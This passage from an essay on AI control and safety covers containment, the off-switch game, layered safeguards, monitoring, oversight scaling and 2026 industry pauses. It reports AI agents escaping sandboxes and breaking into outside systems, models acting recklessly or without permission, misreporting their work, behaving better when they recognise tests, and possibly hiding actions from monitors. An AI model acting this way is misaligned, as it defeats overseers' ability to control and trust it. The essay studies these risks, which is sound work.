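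The programme is due to end in late 2027. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a further round of grants that opened on 4 September 2026, with proposals due by 31 October and decisions by 30 November.

Dalrymple described the aim in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous by itself but useful inside a well-built reactor. The AI works in a container and produces software with a proof. People take out only the software, so nobody has to prove that the AI itself is safe.

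This is a more careful version of the box that Vinge thought hopeless, because nobody has to read the machine's advice and decide whether to trust it. The machine could still hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 programs all satisfy the specification, its choice can carry ten bits of information to an accomplice outside. According to the podcast's notes, Dalrymple's solution is to add tie-breaking rules until only one answer is correct. The choice then carries no information, much as an intercepted one-time pad message reveals nothing. He estimates, according to the notes, that work of this kind could make up 5% to 12% of GDP. Such work leaves out most of what people want from AI, including conversation, since there is no uniquely correct way to comfort a friend or advise a patient.

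Dalrymple also no longer expects the world to agree to use AI only in this way. The method can protect people from the AI systems inside such containers, but not from a dangerous one that somebody runs outside them. ARIA still has a good chance of making important software harder to attack, but even complete success would not produce an absolute safeguard against strong AI.

### The off-switch game

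Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that a machine uncertain about its own goals would accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned a similar idea into a theorem.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can take the action at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

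Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Waiting is best, even though the robot may be switched off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. The robot treats the human's decision as information about what she wants, so it needs no special rule about off switches and doesn't have to be indifferent to being switched off.

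But people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, and the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The expected value is 0.90 if the robot acts at once and 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.85 if it waits for the human to decide. A robot trying to do what is best for the human therefore bypasses the switch.

| Possible values of the action | Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait for the human |
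|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (60%) or −2 (40%) | 0% | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| +1 (95%) or −1 (5%) | 0% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| +1 (95%) or −1 (5%) | 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| +1 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 10% | 0.45 | 0.81 |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot waits only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be, so it has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's design. The last row is more encouraging, because a robot that knows its mistake could cause a very large loss will still wait for a fallible human. The dangerous case is a robot that is confident but wrong about the size of the loss.

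Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw that a robot shouldn't always defer to people. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. For adults, their model assumes that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. In their formula, a person who is wrong 10% of the time when one unit is at stake is wrong only about 1.2% of the time with two units, and about once in 3.5 billion decisions with ten. This assumption is plausible for a driver who sees a cliff ahead. It is much too optimistic for a committee approving a reactor designed by a superintelligence, because a fatal flaw can be just as hard to see as a trivial one.

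Later work has mostly spelled out the conditions under which a robot would let people switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain asks permission too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if people aren't fully rational, a robot without any uncertainty will disable the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised: if the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch first, then learn what they want and decide what to do. A superintelligence that could read everyone's messages would have many other ways to learn what people want.

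The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a machine that would have no preference between being switched off early and being switched off late, and would compare only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would have little reason to spend effort keeping itself running, and the design doesn't depend on uncertainty about goals. It is hard, however, to train a machine that really has such preferences and keeps them in situations unlike its training.

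### Why a robot might not want to ask

The philosopher Sven Neth questioned the reasoning behind the theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He points out that the robot defers because it expects to gain from learning what the human wants. The general principle that free information never makes you worse off on average comes from a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. That principle holds only for someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update their beliefs by the standard rule of probability.

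Neth thinks an advanced AI might do neither. People who worry about the worst case sometimes have reason to avoid information that could mislead them, and developers may want AI systems to share that caution. Exact updating is also so hard to compute that no realistic machine could always do it. A machine that understood this would assign some probability to updating wrongly, and in some situations it would rationally refuse to learn. Neth doesn't estimate how common these situations would be, so his argument removes the guarantee but doesn't show that robots would usually resist.

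His other objection applies even to a perfect reasoner. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. If Rob books at once, the expected value is 40. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 90% of the time, and the average value in those cases is 45. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking at once.

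Rob might sometimes mishear Alice and take a yes for a no, or the reverse. On these figures, an error rate of just over 1.2% makes asking her worse than booking at once, so a bad phone line can deprive Alice of her say even if she is perfectly rational. The more confident Rob is before asking, the lower the error rate at which asking becomes worse.

Neth also notes that a machine that lets people switch it off might still try to change their preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard found the same flaw in his own design in 2012. All of these results assume a machine that compares expected values. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the architecture of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule, so the theorem doesn't show whether a particular model will let people switch it off.

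## Safeguards on working AI systems, 2016–2026

Developers have to judge a language model by how they trained it, how it behaves in tests and what barriers surround it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out an early agenda for this practical work. It listed ways that ordinary learning systems, rather than a superintelligence, could go wrong. For example, a machine might earn its reward in a way its designers never intended, or do work too long and complicated for people to check.

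Many AI companies now have written policies on the most severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them and says they aim to keep risks "at an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither standard describes an absolute safeguard, because a company can meet either one and still expect something to go wrong one day.

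### Layers, thresholds and safety cases

The usual approach is to layer several imperfect safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends. Over 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A diagram in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but the next slice will probably block whatever gets through.

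The layers of safeguards against people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks are fairly standard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five: filtering the training data, further training (to refuse dangerous requests, for instance), monitoring, restricting access, and testing before release.

These layers still fail. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, and 50 attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a company can suspend an account after the third try. An imperfect filter is therefore much more useful when combined with monitoring.

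Developers also use layers of safeguards against misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers, whose importance changes as a model moves from training to release. During training, OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes (restricted computing environments, the modern form of confinement), because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, which is roughly what the futurists wanted from goal design. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once people use a model for real work, it needs wider access, so more depends on its alignment. The keepers of Vinge's prisoner faced the same trade-off between confinement and usefulness.

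Capability thresholds determine when a company must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

This works only if the company can tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques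 such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

Safety cases bring the evidence together. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that AI systems are "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The measures that control it are strong enough to prevent one.
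- It could cause one, but it is trustworthy.
- It is too capable for people to judge, but credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Confining an AI system is one way to argue that the controls on it are strong enough, while designing its goals is meant to make the system itself trustworthy. Drexler's AI systems that check one another would serve as advisers on whether a system is safe. The easiest argument to establish is that a system is unable to cause serious harm, but developers can no longer make this argument as their models become more capable.

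OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. This is better than relying on one manager's approval, but the managers share an employer and work from the same evidence, so they may well make the same mistakes.

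The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers argue that a system is safe in a given context. A good argument that a model is safe to train offline therefore doesn't show that it is safe to sell.

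### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That year, other agents at OpenAI and elsewhere reached external systems without permission during tests or training.

These agents resemble Vinge's escaped prisoner, but their escapes don't show that containment is impossible. In July the agents had reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and training runs, which it considered the highest risk, but the breach began in an evaluation. A separate escape in September began with a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).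 People can correct such errors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one outside testing firm.

But the incidents support Vinge's assumption that a persistent prisoner will find some way out, which he had backed only with a thought experiment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they reached a barrier, while a model trained for very long tasks often kept trying. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* warns that even if control is possible in principle, people are far closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

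Nobody knows how many ways out of the rebuilt environment remain. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack it and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In October METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several more flaws from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

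A standard way to estimate how many flaws such searches miss is to compare the results of two teams working independently. If each team finds ten flaws and only two appear on both lists, each seems to have found about a fifth of the flaws. The total is then probably near 50, of which 32 are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, and a superintelligence might find the harder ones.

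Using AI agents as testers is a small version of Drexler's plan to have AI engineers design the shields, and it is partly circular in the same way. Engineers can check and close any hole an agent reports, whatever the agent's goals are, but if it reports none, they have to trust that it tried to find one. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the problems it wanted to study.

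### Knowing when to stop a machine

Monitoring is meant to supply the signals that Wiener's patient with ataxia lacked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which simple detectors look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine that model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can review the whole record and decide whether to call a person.

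OpenAI replayed the record of the July breach through this system. It raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay favored the system, because OpenAI had expanded it after the breach, and agents in a recording can't change their tactics to avoid new monitors. The September escape was a fairer test. The monitors, the next layer of protection after the sandbox, flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

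These times are hard to reconcile with Vinge's picture of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers. Thirty hours would be about 3,400 years for that prisoner. The agents in July needed 30 hours just to get from one set of computers to another, so people would have had plenty of time to intervene if an alarm had gone off. In 1998, More had argued that a fast mind still has to wait for a slower world. A more capable agent would presumably need less time, though.

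OpenAI has also built a modern version of Turing's power switch. Its "Control Room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build one into each experiment.

Vinge expected effective restraints to make a machine clearly inferior to its unrestrained rivals. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is a substantial increase, but probably not enough to drive most customers to an unmonitored rival. The estimate doesn't cover stricter sandboxes, which OpenAI said had significantly delayed its research.

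### Weaker supervisors and stronger systems

No superintelligence exists on which to test Kurzweil's premise that greater intelligence always defeats lesser, so researchers use pairs of existing models. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises their question as whether a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels could exceed that supervisor's capabilities.

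A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperformed the weaker model. With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, the much stronger GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, as long as the training also encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers. GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly showed it which task people wanted done, so it didn't have to copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. But the experiment involved no deception, and the results were much poorer when GPT-4 had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer.

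*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied opponents instead. It treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger player, and gave each an Elo score like those of chess players. In its model, a player's score in a particular game stays flat until the player is able to play at all, then rises with general ability, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps. Kurzweil's premise does not allow for that upper plateau, but some games, such as noughts and crosses, do have one.

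Engels and colleagues applied their model to four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about 9%, and in three of the games the overseer does little better. Its success rate falls further when the system it oversees is stronger. These results contradict the word "always", but an overseer that succeeds one time in ten is hardly a safeguard. More encouragingly, the same gap in ability leaves the overseer with roughly even odds in Debate, so developers may be able to choose arrangements that favour the weaker side.

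The rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages. If each of ten stages succeeded 95% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 60% of the time. A bad model that got through the third stage would also supervise the fourth.

A weak monitor can still be useful if harm takes many actions. Suppose an agent needs 30 suspicious actions to do serious damage, and the monitor has only a 10% chance of noticing each one. The chance that it notices at least one is about 96%. This assumes that the chances are independent. A flaw like the one METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, would remove most of the monitor's chances to notice anything at once.

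Games are a doubtful guide to superintelligence. Each has fixed rules and a definite result, while people may never find out whether a machine's economic advice was honest. A superintelligence could also act outside the game, or use a strategy that no current model can show researchers. Evidence from working systems is worrying, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable, according to InfoCom. It therefore proposes that the first shared threshold depend on whether people can still monitor a model.

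### Models that recognise tests

Supervision would matter less if developers could be confident that a model had good goals. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay in which OpenAI's leaders argue that even a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. But people would have much less to fear from losing control of a machine whose goals really were good for them.

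Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each new model. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as most of the company's best earlier models but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Studies of the model's internal activity indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard that a machine could know what its makers meant and still act on something else, and Mythos 5 looks like a mild real example. The actions served a user's goal, so they resemble Wiener's bottle factory more than a revolt.

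More capable models don't consistently behave worse. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less aligned than the company's more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. At OpenAI, however, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI decided not to release it.

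Good scores mean less if a model can tell when people are testing it. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models did that it might be in a test, while Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in any earlier generation. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although interfering with a network's internal activity can also have side effects.

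Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tests, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 60% of the tests, it misbehaves in 1 of every 400 that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 99%, it misbehaves in 1 of every 10 that it doesn't recognise, which may be closer to its behaviour in real use.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on Less Wrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that reading its written reasoning misses whatever it leaves unwritten. Many of the evaluators were also models of the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem among programmers in 1986. The post claims that some of the system card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

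Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that testing a model with single prompts and measuring refusal rates may not reveal how it behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first and grant it after the user has gradually changed the subject.

Some models can now recognise a test, which is part of what Bostrom's treacherous turn requires. But none of these results shows a model behaving well until it is strong enough to turn on people, and a model doing that would be unlikely to take reckless actions during testing.

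OpenAI's guidelines include two precautions against being misled by a model. Developers should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward or penalise it during training. Otherwise, a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out and behave just as badly.

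Outside assessors have started to examine these questions inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the others, because finding no attempts means little if people couldn't have noticed one. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

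Developers have corrected some faults. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. After it trained them on this ability, they stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also added new safeguards to its long-running model and replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These repairs address failures that people had already seen, but a machine with a hidden goal might never fail visibly.

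### Retraining, copying and gradual release

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design a machine's goals deliberately. Developers now train a network on large amounts of text, adjust its behaviour with rewards, and then test it to see how it turned out. Hibbard came closer to this, since he wanted machines to learn from rewards. Nobody can look up the goals in the code, but developers can try again when they dislike the result. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. Yudkowsky had planned for programmers who might get only one chance. Developers have had many, but they will keep getting them only while a bad model is too weak to stop people from replacing it.

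The futurists also tended to imagine a single machine facing its keepers. A trained network is a file, so a company can run thousands of copies and put the same model in the same situation repeatedly, which no guard could do with Vinge's prisoner. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But at that rate, a model used a million times a day could still fail 3,000 times daily. Copies may also cooperate, so OpenAI's sandbox tests include agents trying to contact other agents they should be isolated from.

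Good's intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct mistakes, but developers have so far released their models in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release don't always predict real behaviour (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). When OpenAI's long-running model showed problems that earlier tests had missed, only a limited group inside the company was using it. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use. As of July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

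Gradual release is still trial and error, and it starts too late to catch some errors. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so even the most careful release to customers would not have prevented the breach.

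## Competition, restraint and pauses in practice, 2015–2026

After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work. The pauses are some evidence against Vinge's view that competition would make restraint futile, and for Joy's belief that people could choose to stop. Kurzweil expected customers to steer technology towards human values by rejecting what harmed them, so whether the pauses support him depends on why the companies stopped. A short pause can't refute Vinge by itself, because a company that stops for a fortnight may just let a rival get ahead.

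### New companies and an early delay

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly because founders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk didn't want Google to control advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk announced his own company, xAI, in 2023. Worry about how others would develop AI helped create all three companies, and each added a competitor to the race, which fits Vinge's view well.

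In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two recent graduates released their own copy that August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI published the original in November. Frontier models now cost so much to train that only a few companies could copy one this way. That makes it more practical for those companies to agree on a delay, at least until the cost falls.

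### Three public appeals

The Asilomar conference that Kurzweil attended in January 2017 produced 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Another was that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" (Future of Life Institute, *AI Principles*). The principles had no deadlines or inspectors. When the Future of Life Institute (2017) discussed the principle on avoiding races that August, it raised the problem of trade secrets, as Joy had. A California resolution reprinted the whole list in 2023 (LegiScan), but by then the AI race was much faster.

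The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its 31,810 signatories included Musk and Bengio. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but didn't explain how outsiders would do so. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) added that other AI research and existing products could continue.

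No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk announced xAI less than four months after the letter appeared. But in April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the letter asked without changing its plans. Outsiders could not easily have told a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between models.

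In the third appeal, in October 2025, signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. This is close to Joy's relinquishment, except that the ban could be lifted. The signatories also did not demand an absolute safeguard.

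The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, including eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the ban. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The term in official American documents now covers a chatbot on a government website as well as the machines that the signatories wanted to prohibit.

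### Anthropic's pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is strong evidence for Vinge's view, because a company founded on concern for safety gave up a restraint to keep pace. The new condition would also work badly if every company adopted it. Only one company can be significantly ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. Nobody would then pause in a close race, which is when Vinge expected people to take the biggest risks.

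Anthropic could reply that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, it would lose influence without making anyone safer. That defence is reasonable if no other company would follow its example. But a few months later Anthropic did stop some of its work, even though it no longer had the pledge.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What stopped | How long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
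| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks | An unreleased model's escape from its sandbox |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Breaches by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model's escape |
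| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

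The two OpenAI pauses covered somewhat different work, but even added together they lasted 25 days, about a seventh of the pause the 2023 letter asked of every laboratory. They show that a company can stop under heavy competition, but not that it would stop long enough to let a rival overtake it.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against Vinge. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up a product it could have sold. But it could keep selling the model's predecessor and hoped to reuse the same base, so it didn't lose its whole investment.

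Customers can see that a model isn't on sale, but a pause in training is much harder to check, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The companies themselves supplied the durations of all the pauses in the table.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's AI monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, weeks before the September pause. They did not examine whether OpenAI had paused. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose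 what it had removed.

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take secrets to a rival. Such evaluators are a small start on the inspections Joy wanted, but they work on terms the company has agreed to, whereas a treaty inspector would need the right to enter without its consent.

### Would companies stop if the others did?

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the statement, since the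 signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't demand that anyone use it yet.

According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which thezvi called the most important open letter in years. It was easy for the companies to endorse because it didn't oblige them to stop anything. Joy had hoped scientists would refuse dangerous work, and these employees didn't promise to do that either. But they did address the weakest part of the 2023 letter, which was how anyone would know that the others had stopped.

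An invented example shows why this matters. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race, and each values the results like this:

| What the company does | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p to it and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better only if p is more than two thirds. Both companies would prefer a joint pause, but they will race if neither trusts the other enough. Reliable inspection could solve this by raising p above two thirds.

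If racing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the industry, then racing is worth 3p + 2. That is always more than the 4p from pausing, so inspection alone won't help. Somebody would also have to punish whoever breaks the agreement. Joy's hopes are much more realistic in the first case, and the second is closer to the race that Vinge described. Statements by the companies' leaders suggest that at least some of them believe they are in the first case, though a company in the second would have reason to say the same.

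Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI advances far faster than political institutions can respond. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The call for coordination is consistent with the company's February policy, because a developer that won't pause alone has good reason to want everyone to pause together.

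Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk also supported Amodei. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models. His example supports Joy's belief that people can choose to hold back. But if Meta won't join a general slowdown, the other companies have less reason to expect one to last, and so less reason to start one.

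### Trump's refusal to slow down

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that on 13 September he warned against slowing AI and complained of "negative forces" predicting things that wouldn't happen. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

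In November, he gave a reason similar to the argument in Vinge's essay. "If we don’t have it, China’s going to have it," he told CBS, in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them after their victory in the midterm elections, as long as the guardrails didn't put America in "a deep second position". He hasn't said which ones he would accept. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

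Trump was wrong that China has no guardrails. It has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, though they deal largely with content and do little about loss of control. His own Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that month that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If America's overall lead were even one year, an 11-day pause would use up about 3% of it. (A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models.)

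Trump's refusal is weaker evidence than it first appears for Vinge's claim, which covered even governments that feared the result. Trump didn't fear it, since in September he called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. His refusal shows that a government that doubts the danger will put competition first. Stronger evidence would be a government that believed in the danger and still refused to slow down.

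America is also trying to slow China. Vinge didn't consider how far a leading country could hold its rivals back. In November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Such controls could give American companies more time to be careful, but they could also persuade China's leaders that any American proposal for a joint pause is a trick to keep them behind.

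### The US–China dialogue

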